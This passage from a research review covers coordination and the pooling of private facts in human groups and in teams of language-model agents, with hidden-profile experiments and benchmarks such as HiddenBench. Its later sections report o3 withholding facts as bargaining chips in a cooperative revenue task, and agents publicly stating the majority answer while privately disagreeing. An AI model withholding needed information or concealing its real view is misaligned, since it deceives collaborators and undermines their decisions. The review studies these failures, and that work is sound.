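Training can also improve a small language model's play. Ramesh and colleagues raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, by about 21% by training it to imitate games by o3 and Grok-3-mini. In a separate run, they used about 6,000 examples from o3's games and rewarded the model for choosing moves that another language model had rated highly. With supplied deductions, this run raised its average score on new shuffles by 7.5 points, or 156%, which put it 4.2 points above GPT-4.1 and about 3 below o4-mini.

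Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. In a guessing game, ten copies of the model each propose a number without seeing the others' proposals, and the sum has to match a hidden target. The group learns only whether its total is too high or too low. The success rate over 200 games rose from 61% to 73%, and from 60.5% to 71.5% in a repeat. The game has no hints or private cards, so this gain suggests that the model got better at adjusting to group feedback, more than at reasoning about what partners know. On questions about events in very long texts, accuracy rose from 37.2% to 43.6%, while performance on a mathematics competition stayed about the same.

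### Language models without a shared convention

Newer models still have trouble when a task depends on one arbitrary signal. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) built nine small games, including Cat & Dog, that each isolate one coordination problem. Some agents chose each move directly, and others wrote a program to play both roles. In the prompts, the researchers told the agents that their partners would come from elsewhere and that they should aim for a high score with them. When choosing moves directly, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast failed often in seven of the nine games.

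In one game of Cat & Dog, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that neither meaning of the light was better than the other, but turned the light on for a cat anyway. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "dog" as the natural meaning of "on", and the team lost 10 points. Gemini described the problem correctly but didn't account for it when it acted, which resembles the gap between literal and functional theory of mind. Hayler and colleagues don't blame theory of mind alone, because an agent may also fail to recognise that no convention exists.

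Some models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so it carried no information. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% after the prompt said that its partner was an identical copy. Having an identical partner would have been a good reason to signal if the model had a consistent convention, but it nearly always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually chose the wall in the original game. Greater general ability has not reliably solved the problem. Among more recent models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

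Language models can use words to coordinate, which Other-Play is designed to ignore. In one game with lettered and numbered options, the program-writing agents nearly always matched A with 1 and C with 2, and scored almost perfectly. In Cat & Dog, the same approach led to conflicting choices. Many programs put the animals in alphabetical order and matched the cat with the first state of the light, but some put "on" first, while others put "off" first because they treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1. The animals' alphabetical order also depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

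The same kind of mismatch appeared in a reduced version of Hanabi. In a typical failure, the recipient assumed that every card its partner hinted at would eventually be playable. Many human players use this convention, but the partner had not followed it.

Hayler and colleagues also gave all agents the same short instruction to avoid any convention that an equivalent one could replace. Agents in Cat & Dog then consistently removed the wall. Agents that chose moves directly failed less often in six of the nine games with Grok 4.1 Fast and in five with GPT-5.2. But in games where agents could have built up a convention as they played, the instruction made them too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option.

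### Hints compared with open conversation

A Hanabi player cannot ask what a hint meant. In Cat & Dog, one exchange about what the light stands for would let Alice and Bob earn 10 points every time. Agents that can talk freely before they act may therefore avoid many of the failures in this section, if they notice the ambiguity and send a message to resolve it.

Other parts of communication are easier in Hanabi than in conversation. Hints are always true and always arrive, and players never have to deal with vague wording. Players can also see the cards their partners can't, so it is fairly obvious what those partners don't know. In an open discussion, nobody marks which facts are private, so a Hanabi score gives little indication of whether an agent would notice, halfway through a long conversation, that only it has a fact the others need.

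## Laboratory experiments on human groups

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave most of their groups of students a hidden profile. In a hidden profile, the facts that all members share favour a wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by pooling the facts that members hold privately. They illustrate this with eleven equally convincing facts, seven for option A and four for option B, divided among three people.

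| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B | Option that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | a₁, a₂, a₃ | b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄ | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Y | a₁, a₄, a₅ | b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄ | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Z | a₁, a₆, a₇ | b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄ | B, by 4 to 3 |
| All three together | a₁ to a₇ | b₁ to b₄ | A, by 7 to 4 |

Everyone knows all four facts in B's favour, but six of the seven facts in A's favour are each known to only one person. All three arrive preferring B without having made any mistake. If they tell each other everything, each hears four new facts for A and none for B.

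### Choosing a student president

Students in the experiment read about three invented candidates for student body president and then met in groups of four to choose one. Each candidate's profile had 16 items, such as a position on dormitory visiting hours, which other students had rated beforehand. Candidate A had eight positive, four neutral and four negative items. B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative ones. A was the best only in the sense that his profile contained more of what students said they wanted.

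In the full-information condition, which had 18 groups, every member read every item. In another 21 groups, each member read all four of A's negative items but only two of his eight positive ones, a different two for each person. Each member also read all four of B's positive items but only one of his four negative ones. For the last 18 groups, the experimenters divided the items so that two members would lean towards B and two towards C. The four members of each group always had every item between them. The experimenters warned everyone that other members might have different information, and collected the sheets before the discussion, so people had to argue from memory.

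| Condition | Members preferring A before discussion | Members preferring A afterwards | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Divided facts, favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Divided facts, splitting B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Across the two divided conditions, 18% of groups chose A, although 23% of their members had preferred A before discussion. On the measure from the first section, with members' initial choices as the floor, discussion widened the gap to full information by 8%. The human groups that Li and colleagues report closed 54% of their gap, so discussion can help.

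Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement between supporters of B and C to bring out more facts about A, but it made no significant difference. The groups' choices depended on how many supporters each candidate had at the start. Of the 47 groups that began with one candidate clearly ahead, 43 chose that candidate. Seven groups chose A even though the facts were divided among their members, and all seven happened to include at least two members who already preferred him.

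### Two meta-analyses

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies conducted over 25 years. Groups mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by about two standard deviations, and were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups with full information. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) cites the second result. "Eight times less likely" probably refers to odds. If 80% of fully informed groups succeeded, their odds would be 4 to 1, and the hidden-profile groups' odds would be 1 to 2, a success rate of 33%. If the figure instead compared success rates, the hidden-profile groups' rate would be 10%.

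Results of individual experiments vary widely around any such average. In Sharika and colleagues' own study, 23 of 44 groups of strangers picked the right candidate for a university post. It probably helped that participants could make notes and knew that one candidate was best and that every attribute counted equally. In an online text-chat experiment reported in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 15 of 46 groups chose correctly without a language model to guide the discussion.

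*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) covers a broader range of teams and tasks, with 72 studies of 4,795 groups and about 17,300 people. The table gives some of its average correlations, which Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch adjusted upwards to allow for unreliable measurement.

| What goes together | Correlation | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing and team performance, all measures | 0.42 | 43 |
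| Mentioning unshared facts and performance | 0.50 | 25 |
| General openness and performance | 0.32 | 19 |
| Information sharing and objective performance, such as profit | 0.21 | 8 |
| A fact being shared and the discussion time it gets | 0.69 | 23 |
| More members able to decide correctly alone, and more sharing | 0.52 | 4 |
| Similarity of members and more sharing | 0.22 | 9 |

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch convert the 0.69 to a difference of 1.38 standard deviations, but they seem to have left out the denominator of the usual formula, 2r/√(1 − r²). The full formula gives 1.9, which is close to the figure from Lu and colleagues.

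The last three rows lead to their most quoted conclusion, that teams share less information when they need it more. Members talk most about what everybody already knows, and they exchange more information when each could have managed alone or when they resemble each other. Only four studies support the finding about members who could have managed alone, and the correlation with similarity is weak. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people who already have the right answer may find it easier to explain their reasons.

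In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three decided which of two professors had received a nomination for a teaching award. The groups spent more of the discussion on shared than on unshared information, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

### Why shared facts come up more often

Part of the bias needs no psychology at all. Suppose that each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others. If n people know it, the chance that at least one of them mentions it is

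1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.3 and three members, a shared fact has a 66% chance of being mentioned and an unshared one 30%. In a group of six, the chance rises to 88% for the shared fact and stays at 30% for the unshared one. This difference arises because more members can mention the shared fact, even if nobody hides information or prefers familiar facts. A value of 0.3 is realistic for at least one experiment, in which Córdova and colleagues' groups without a facilitator disclosed an average of 1.7 of the six private facts about the best candidate, or 28%.

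For the small hidden profile above, the formula predicts that a discussion will mention about 2.5 facts for A and 2.6 for B. An outsider who heard only the discussion would think the options were about equal, although the full count is 7 for A and 4 for B.

Sampling alone should still move some people towards A. Member X starts with three facts for A and four for B. If X weighs every fact equally and forgets none, X will prefer A after hearing two of the four missing facts. At p = 0.3, X hears at least two of them 35% of the time, hears one and ends up with a tie 41% of the time, and hears none and still leans towards B 24% of the time. In the student-president task, members started further from preferring A, but discussion should still have raised support for it. Instead, support fell slightly.

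Stasser and Titus therefore add a second bias to their model, people's tendency to mention mainly facts that support the option they already prefer. Their memory tests fit this. After discussing divided facts, members remembered more of the winning option's good points, most of which they had known from the start, but no more of the unshared facts. The tests are indirect evidence of what members said, since people can hear a fact and forget it.

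### First preferences

Some groups fail even after hearing all the information they need. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, demonstrated this with participants who worked alone. Each participant considered three candidates for a professorship, with 45 facts divided among three lists. One set of participants read a misleading first list, stated a preference, and then received the other two lists. They had as much time as they wanted and eventually received every fact, but only 4 of 16 chose the best candidate.

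Most people could combine the lists. Among those who received all three at once and stated no early preference, 78% chose correctly, compared with 87% of those given a single complete list. Real groups of three with the facts divided among them chose correctly in only 1 of 15 cases, while all five fully informed groups chose correctly.

The share of the groups' failure that this explains depends on how members settle disagreements. If each member independently has a 25% chance of seeing the right answer after a perfect exchange of facts, majority voting in groups of three would succeed 16% of the time, which is not significantly different from the 7% that the real groups achieved. If one correct member can always persuade the others, the success rate should be 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. The real groups fell far short of that, so under this assumption something in the discussion must also have gone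 wrong. All these percentages are imprecise because the samples were small, with 16 individuals and 15 groups.

Faulmüller and colleagues think that people examine a fact more closely when it contradicts their preference, and therefore find more wrong with it. They describe an earlier experiment in which readers of a complete discussion transcript rated the quality of facts higher when those facts fitted their first choice. In Chu and Shen's terms, sampling is a failure of selection and this biased evaluation is a failure of utilisation. Asking members to share more would address only sampling.

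People are also rewarded socially for saying what others already know. Teammates can confirm a shared fact but not an unshared one, and this confirmation makes the shared fact seem more accurate and relevant and encourages the group to repeat it. To separate this effect from that of early preferences, Faulmüller and colleagues gave students an invented transcript in which two partners confirmed facts that mostly favoured candidate B. Of the students whose own first list had favoured C, 58% stayed with C and 19% moved to B. When the first list and the confirmed facts both favoured B, 58% again stayed with their first choice. Confirmation therefore had no visible effect beyond that of a first preference. But an invented colleague's written agreement is a weak substitute for a real person's, and the experiment couldn't test whether people repeat shared facts to win approval.

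Repetition may have an effect of its own. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people fail to correct for having heard the same argument several times. The participants who received three lists at once saw each shared fact three times and did nearly as well as those who saw it once (78% against 87%), which suggests that repetition did little harm there. However, the groups were so small that the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

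### The director task

To volunteer the right fact, a person has to notice that somebody else lacks it. Adults can usually answer questions about what another person knows, but *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (Keysar, Lin and Barr, 2003) argues that they don't reliably use this ability when interpreting what others do.

In their game, a "director" tells a participant which objects to move around a grid. Before the game starts, the participant hides an object, such as a roll of sticky tape, in a bag, and so knows that the director has not seen it. The director later asks for "the tape", meaning a cassette tape that both can see. Participants often took this to mean the hidden roll, and some tried to move the bag. They could easily have said that the director didn't know what was in it. The result resembles the gap between literal and functional theory of mind that Riemer and colleagues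 later measured in language models.

Critics question whether the mistakes are failures of perspective-taking. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* compares the scripted requests that directors give in these studies with the requests of unscripted speakers, and finds the scripted ones less informative. A listener who expects a helpful description may reasonably think that "the tape" fits the sticky tape better, because a cooperative speaker who meant the cassette would have said "the cassette". On this view, the listener is reasoning about the speaker but is misled because the experimenters' script breaks the rules of conversation.

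Rubio-Fernández (2017) disputes that passing the test requires theory of mind. A participant could pass by ignoring every object the director can't see, which takes attention but no thought about the director's beliefs.

An experiment in *Why are there limits on theory of mind use?* bears on this second objection. Adults made more errors when they had to follow instructions from the speaker's perspective than when they had to follow an arbitrary rule. If the task tested only the ability to ignore certain objects, the reason for ignoring them should not matter much. Taking the speaker's perspective therefore seems to add a difficulty of its own, though this doesn't answer the complaint about unnatural requests. The director task is better evidence that listeners can make these errors when a request is ambiguous than that they often make them in ordinary conversation.

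### Overestimated understanding

Speakers make a related mistake when they overestimate how well they are understood. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly had people read ambiguous sentences aloud while trying to convey one particular meaning. One example was "Angela shot the man with the gun", which leaves open who had the gun. Speakers knew the sentences were ambiguous, and after each one they judged whether their partner had understood.

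The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, reports that the speakers thought they had been understood 72% of the time. The university's own report, Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, gives a sample of 40 pairs and a misunderstanding rate of 39%, so listeners understood only 61% of the sentences.

Both reports add that when speakers thought they were understood, they were wrong 46% of the time. That can't be right if the other figures are. The numbers fit together only if 46% is the share of *misunderstood* sentences that speakers thought had got across, and 12%, which Schonwlad gives for the opposite error, is the share of understood sentences that they thought had failed:

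0.61 × 0.88 + 0.39 × 0.46 = 0.72

A speaker who felt understood was then wrong about a quarter of the time (0.18 out of 0.72), which is still a large error rate, and the errors were mostly in one direction.

Knowing what they mean isn't enough to make speakers overestimate how well they are understood. Keysar and Henly also played recordings to observers who knew the intended meaning, and these observers did not systematically overestimate how much listeners had understood. Keysar suggests that the effort of speaking makes it hard for speakers to see how unclear the result is.

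*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022) found a much larger gap with 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers sitting back to back. Speakers said short phrases such as "What have you been up to?", each with four possible meanings. Listeners chose the right meaning 44% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Speakers believed that listeners had succeeded 70% of the time, and listeners believed they had succeeded 85% of the time. In 61% of cases, both believed the message had been understood, and they were wrong in 48% of those cases. Confidence had a correlation of only about 0.2 with accuracy, so it hardly helped to identify the errors.

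The researchers then played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese. These listeners got 35% right and believed they had got 65%. The speakers knew that the listeners would not understand the language but still expected them to get 50% right.

A speaker with this illusion has no reason to repeat or clarify a message. In the notation of the first section, A acts as if K_A(K_B(φ)) were true when even K_B(φ) is false. However, neither experiment let listeners ask questions. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* says that its results apply most directly to one-way messages such as emails and voicemails, and only tentatively to conversation, where people can discover and repair misunderstandings. On the other hand, people in the experiments were warned about every ambiguity, as they would not be in a real conversation.

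### Knowing who knows what

A person who sees that a fact is missing still has to know whom to ask or tell. Daniel Wegner introduced the term "transactive memory" in the 1980s for a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. Groups without it easily misroute messages.

In a 1991 experiment by Wegner, Ralph Erber and Paula Raymond, dating couples remembered more between them than pairs of strangers did. When the experimenters told each partner which topics to remember, the couples did worse than the strangers, presumably because the instructions clashed with a division of labour they already had.

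Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble a radio, either alone or in the groups they would later work in. Groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes. This might have been because members learned who was good at what, or for other reasons, such as practice in talking to each other. To test this, Moreland and Myaskovsky (2000) trained people separately and gave them written information about each other's skills. These groups did about as well as those that had trained together, which is fairly strong evidence that training together helped because members learned each other's skills.

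The radio assembly task lacks the misleading shared facts of a hidden profile. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) came closer to one with a murder mystery in which each of three members had extra clues about one suspect. Groups discussed more of the unshared clues when the experimenters publicly announced which member knew more about which suspect, but telling each member privately about their own expertise did not have this effect. It mattered that everyone heard the announcement together, as with the father's announcement to the muddy children.

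Knowing who knows what could have a different effect on decisions that depend on judgement, where members may trust the named expert without asking for the evidence. *How do small groups make decisions?* applies this research to committees that assess trainee doctors. It treats this knowledge as one of several influences on how well a group shares and discusses information.

### From strangers to working teams

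Experiments with strangers are good at isolating causes. Researchers decide at random who receives which facts, so the difference between 83% and 18% must come from how they divided the information. Participants have little reason to keep anything from people they have just met and will probably never see again, so conflicts of interest are unlikely to explain much of the failure. Such conflicts are harder to rule out in working teams, where colleagues may compete for credit or promotion.

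The same experiments provide little evidence about how often real teams fail. In a hidden profile, the shared facts favor one option and the private facts favor another, and researchers arrange this deliberately. Stasser and Titus also describe ways of dividing the same eleven facts so that every member prefers the better option from the start, and the group can choose correctly by following those preferences. A success rate of 18% or 33% can't be used to estimate how many hiring committees choose the wrong person unless we also know how often their information forms a hidden profile.

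Familiarity between group members can help or hurt. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, asked groups to identify the culprit in a criminal case. When everyone had all the clues, groups of strangers did best. When each member had some unique clues, groups in which two or all of the members knew each other did better, because they pooled information while strangers tended to add up individual opinions. This suggests that experiments on strangers overstate the problem. But *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* cites earlier research in which speakers overestimated how well they had communicated even more with close friends, perhaps because friends may leave more unsaid.

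Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that information sharing correlated more strongly with performance in studies that count unshared facts (0.50) than in those that measure openness (0.32). This difference could reflect the kind of sharing, the kind of team or the method. The studies that count unshared facts relied more on temporary groups and experimental manipulation, while those that measure openness relied more on existing teams and on reports from members, who may overstate openness after their team has done well.

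At least one of these failures also occurs among trained, experienced people with a strong reason to communicate well. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* describes a 2010 study by Chang and colleagues of junior doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of the patients, the incoming doctor did not recognise the departing doctor's most important point as the most important, although both thought the handover had gone well.

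## Language models that leave facts unshared

Researchers can give language models the same kind of task that Stasser and Titus gave their students, and can also do things that are difficult with people, such as forcing every member of a group to disclose everything at once. HiddenBench, a benchmark built by Li and colleagues, contains 65 hidden profiles. Three are their own, five come from published experiments on people, and the other 57 come from 200 candidates that GPT-4.1 wrote. They kept a candidate only if GPT-4.1 agents answered correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts, and at most 20% of the time with only their own share, before any discussion.

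Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, each in groups of copies of itself. After discussion, 30.1% of the agents' answers were right on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents with full information. The task filter doesn't explain this gap, because it is based only on the agents' answers before discussion. The agents did not know that they had different facts.

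### Four facts that matter in pairs

In one task, four community leaders have to choose where to evacuate their village. West City lies across a bridge, East Town lies beyond a tunnel, and North Hill has a driveway and walking trails. All four leaders know that West City has hotels stocked with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without much privacy. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the trails to North Hill. Each leader has one further fact:

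- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading to the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The first two facts together mean the bridge is about to flood, and the last two mean the way to the tunnel is closed. The driveway to North Hill is still open, so North Hill is the right answer.

These facts are complementary, like the order and the delivery in the connector example. A leader who knows about the fire but not where the truck was going has no reason to connect the fire with the tunnel, and a fact that seems irrelevant is easy to leave out.

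This is one of the three tasks on which groups of people closed 54% of the gap to full information and GPT-4.1 groups closed 31% (see the first section). Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on the whole benchmark, rose from 21.7% accuracy before discussion to 67.1% after it. Its full-information score was 98.1%, so it closed about 59% of the gap. That figure covers all 65 tasks and the human figure covers only three, so the comparison doesn't show that Gemini pools facts better than people do. At the other extreme, GPT-5 Nano was no more accurate after discussion than before. Models that did well with full information did not reliably do well in groups.

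### Where the facts get lost

Li and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time to find out what goes wrong. The table gives results for GPT-4.1. Accuracy is the share of members who chose the right option at the end.

| Procedure | Tasks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion, 5 rounds | 3 | 10.8% |
| Ordinary discussion, 15 rounds | 3 | 23.3% |
| Ordinary discussion, 20 rounds | 3 | 13.3% |
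| Agents know that their facts differ | 3 | 36.7% |
| Instruction to share all information | 3 | 46.7% |
| Ordinary discussion | 18 | 3.7% |
| Two-stage exchange | 18 | 80.0% |
| Forced disclosure | 18 | 92.6% |

More discussion did not solve the problem. Accuracy was lower with 20 rounds than with 15, though with only three tasks this could be chance. Prompting the models to cooperate or to reason step by step made no clear difference. Telling them to share everything doubled accuracy, but it stayed below the 73.3% they reached on the same tasks when given full information.

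Accuracy also fell from 51% in groups of three to 32% in groups of four and 2% in groups of seven. Some decline is likely even if agents in large groups share facts just as often, because each extra member has another fact that the group needs. If each member had an 80% chance of sharing its private fact and the group needed all of them, success would fall from 51% with three members to 21% with seven. The comparison is also rough because groups of different sizes worked on different tasks, with only five tasks for each size above four.

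Forced disclosure is the most informative test. Software added everything an agent knew to its first message, and accuracy rose to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models could evidently reach the right conclusion once they had the facts. In Chu and Shen's terms, the main failure was therefore one of selection. (An extra agent that summarised each round did much less for GPT-4.1, presumably because it could repeat only what others had already disclosed.)

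With forced disclosure, every fact arrives in the first round, before anyone has argued for an option, so the test doesn't show that agents would use a fact equally well if it arrived late. People in Faulmüller and colleagues' experiment also did well when they received all the facts at once, but they did badly when they had to state a preference first. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) finds that disclosing evidence and using it are separate bottlenecks in groups of language models.

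### Why a short exchange worked better than an instruction

Agents reveal less in the two-stage exchange than under forced disclosure. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the current favourite may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. This brought accuracy to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 74.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

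The improvement from 3.7% to 80.0% probably exaggerates the benefit, though 80% is still far above the 34% or so that GPT-4.1 averaged across all 65 tasks. Given that average, 3.7% is surprisingly low for a set made up of the three original tasks and 15 chosen at random. Flash-Lite's reported baseline on this set, 4.3%, is also hard to reconcile with its 66.7% on three tasks in another test. Those were apparently the same three original tasks, and that score alone would give it at least 11% on the set of 18. The setup must have differed in some way besides the choice of tasks.

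The exchange may have worked better than the instruction partly because the instruction conflicted with another part of the prompt. The standard prompt asks agents to keep each response to one or two sentences. An agent in the evacuation task has eight facts, seven shared and one private, which would be hard to fit into that space, while one or two facts fit easily. Chu and Shen's agents likewise left out facts that they had room for when their instructions suggested sending only a few.

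The request for a reason against the favourite probably matters more. If each agent in the evacuation task picked four of its eight facts at random over the two rounds, it would mention its private fact half the time, and the group would mention all four private facts only one time in sixteen. The agents must have chosen much better than at random. The shared facts make the wrong option look good, so an agent looking for an objection to it will often raise its private fact. The exchange also delays the vote, so agents have less opportunity to agree early and stop looking. Li and colleagues noticed that weaker groups often settled on an answer before anyone had mentioned the private facts.

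Because the exchange combines these changes, the results don't show how much each contributed. They may also overstate how well the request for objections works. GPT-4.1 wrote the benchmark's tasks and was instructed to make the private facts rule out the tempting wrong answer. In a real team, private facts may just as easily support the favourite, and a request for objections would then be less likely to bring them out.

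Having one agent oppose the others does not reliably make up for unshared facts. When Li and colleagues told one of four agents to act as an adversary, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%.

### Free facts and a public directory

HiddenBench agents don't know who holds which facts. In Yadav and colleagues' revenue task, described in the first section, a public directory lists who holds each fact, and sharing is free. Each of the ten agents starts with ten facts. An agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular facts, and earns $10,000 for each task it submits.

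A simple program that requests every missing fact, answers every request and submits every finished task completes 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The table gives each model's output as a percentage of this ceiling. It also shows how output changed when senders received a $1,000 bonus for each fact they shared, and how often an agent's written reasoning contained terms for withholding or bargaining.

| Model | Ordinary play | Code makes requests | Code answers requests | Change with bonus | Reasoning about withholding |
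|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | +1.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | −4.7% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | +19.6% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | +46.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | +74.5% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | +9.6% | 0.1% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | +190.7% | 39.3% |
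| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | +20.3% | 0.3% |

o3 reached 17% of the ceiling, while o3-mini, a weaker model, reached 50%. Across the eight models, output had almost no correlation with a general measure of ability (0.16), though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when code made the requests and the agents only had to answer them and submit their tasks. It did badly when code answered the requests and the agents only had to ask and submit, so its main weakness was probably in asking for facts or submitting tasks. The pattern was reversed for o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three withhold facts by choice.

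### Refusal or overload

That conclusion fits o3-mini poorly. In ordinary play, it answered 95% of the requests it received. A desire to withhold facts would not easily explain why it failed to share them mainly when code made the requests. Its reasoning almost never mentioned withholding, even though the sample comes from runs in which it completed only 27 tasks on average.

Overload is a plausible alternative explanation. Code requested every missing fact from its listed holders in every round, and the reported averages imply that messages per run rose from roughly 450 to 820. The share of requests that o3-mini answered fell to 76.5%. At that rate, if each answer is independent, all four facts for a task would arrive at the first attempt only about a third of the time, compared with 80% in ordinary play.

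A second result is harder to explain by withholding. Of the tasks for which it held all four facts, o3-mini submitted 95% in ordinary play but only 61% when code made the requests. Agents earn revenue by submitting, so even a selfish agent would have kept submitting. The extra requests seem to have distracted o3-mini from tasks it could finish. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did very well under the same conditions, so overload would have to affect some models much more than others. Varying the number of automated requests would test this directly.

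The evidence that o3 chose to withhold facts is stronger. o3 planned to use facts as bargaining chips, and the bonus raised its output from 34 tasks to 100. But choice probably doesn't fully explain o3's behavior either, because in ordinary play it submitted only 45% of the tasks for which it had every fact, compared with all such tasks when code answered the requests.

Telling agents to request what they need, send what others request and submit at once also raised o3's output by 83%, with no payment for doing so. If o3 had been deliberately competing, this instruction should have made little difference, so o3 may partly have misunderstood what cooperation required. The standard prompt could encourage that misunderstanding, since it shows every agent's revenue and mentions that agents can alter the facts they send. Hiding the revenue figures, along with public messages and the agent's own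 past reasoning, raised o3's output by 22% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%.

The runs with 20 agents give mixed evidence of overload. Yadav and colleagues report that the share of finished tasks that o3-mini submitted fell from 95% with ten agents to 47% with 20, but the second figure seems to be a different measure, because it equals the number of completed tasks divided by a ceiling of 400. Measured as a share of the ceiling, o3-mini's result barely changed, from 50% to 47%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from about 41% to 20%.

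### Puzzles that show what is missing

Shi and colleagues tested calibrated probabilities on a maze task from *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). In the original version, question marks cover the hidden half of each agent's map, and both agents must agree before each move. They may talk in any format for up to 50 turns. The score is how far along the shortest path they get, where 1 means they reach the goal.

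Davidson and colleagues also tested a full-information condition, in which a single agent had both half-maps. Most of the 32 models could solve at least part of a maze this way, but nearly all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves. Small models trained to imitate larger ones often had the largest drops. Pairs of GPT-5 scored 0.99, while pairs of GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39 and reached the goal in 1% of attempts.

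The opening messages suggest one reason. In its first message, o3 typically defined a coordinate system, stated the starting position and asked for the missing cells. GPT-4.1-mini explained the map's symbols but proposed no way to name locations. Smaller models often never shared their maps and asked about cells as they went along. Across 53 pairings, a score for sharing maps, combining them and agreeing on the start and goal had a correlation of 0.69 with success. The link persisted after Davidson and colleagues controlled for model strength, but they did not manipulate what agents shared, so it may not be causal.

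The score also depended on which model spoke first. When o3 worked with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 opened and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. When GPT-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly copied its vague style instead of setting up a better one.

Some pairs sent the right facts and still failed. In one conversation, a Grok-3 agent gave coordinates with the row first, and its partner read them with the column first. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so neither agent had an early sign of the mistake. This failure is closer to the mismatched conventions in Hanabi than to withheld information.

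*AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) removed most of the difficulty of navigation. Alice knows the order of five shapes but not their colours, and Bob knows the colour of each shape but not the order. If each sends everything at once, they can finish in two of their ten turns. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 did this and solved all 30 puzzles. Without feedback on their progress, Claude 3.5 solved 67% and GPT-4o 43%, and most of the weaker models sent one item at a time. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2-11B solved none. They tended to ignore their partner's messages, and in one conversation two Llama agents kept repeating their own messages. When a single agent had all the facts, GPT-3.5 solved every five-piece puzzle and Llama solved 80% of them, so lack of skill doesn't explain their score of zero.

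An earlier version of the prompt caused another failure, in which some agents sent no facts at all. Cadet and colleagues suspected that these agents thought their partner could see their actions as well as their messages, so they rewrote the prompt to explain that a partner sees only the messages. If the suspicion was right, the agents withheld facts because they thought their partner already had them.

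GPT-5's near-perfect results on both puzzles are a poor guide to its performance on a hidden profile. On HiddenBench, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning fell 75 percentage points short of its own full-information score, the largest shortfall of any model. The lower reasoning setting may account for part of the difference, but the puzzles are also easier to coordinate on. A question mark on a map shows exactly what an agent lacks, and Alice's instructions state what Bob knows, so sending everything is an obvious plan. On HiddenBench, nothing shows an agent that one of its facts is private.

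### Newer models and trained groups

Most of the models above date from 2025 or earlier. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including the more recent Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a hidden-profile task they designed. To detect agents that disagreed with the majority but didn't say so, they asked each agent for its answer twice, once in a message to the group and once in a private query.

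Their mathematical model uses three rates. An agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway with probability c. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. Open disagreement makes agents reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them towards the right answer. A small minority with the right answer grows only if

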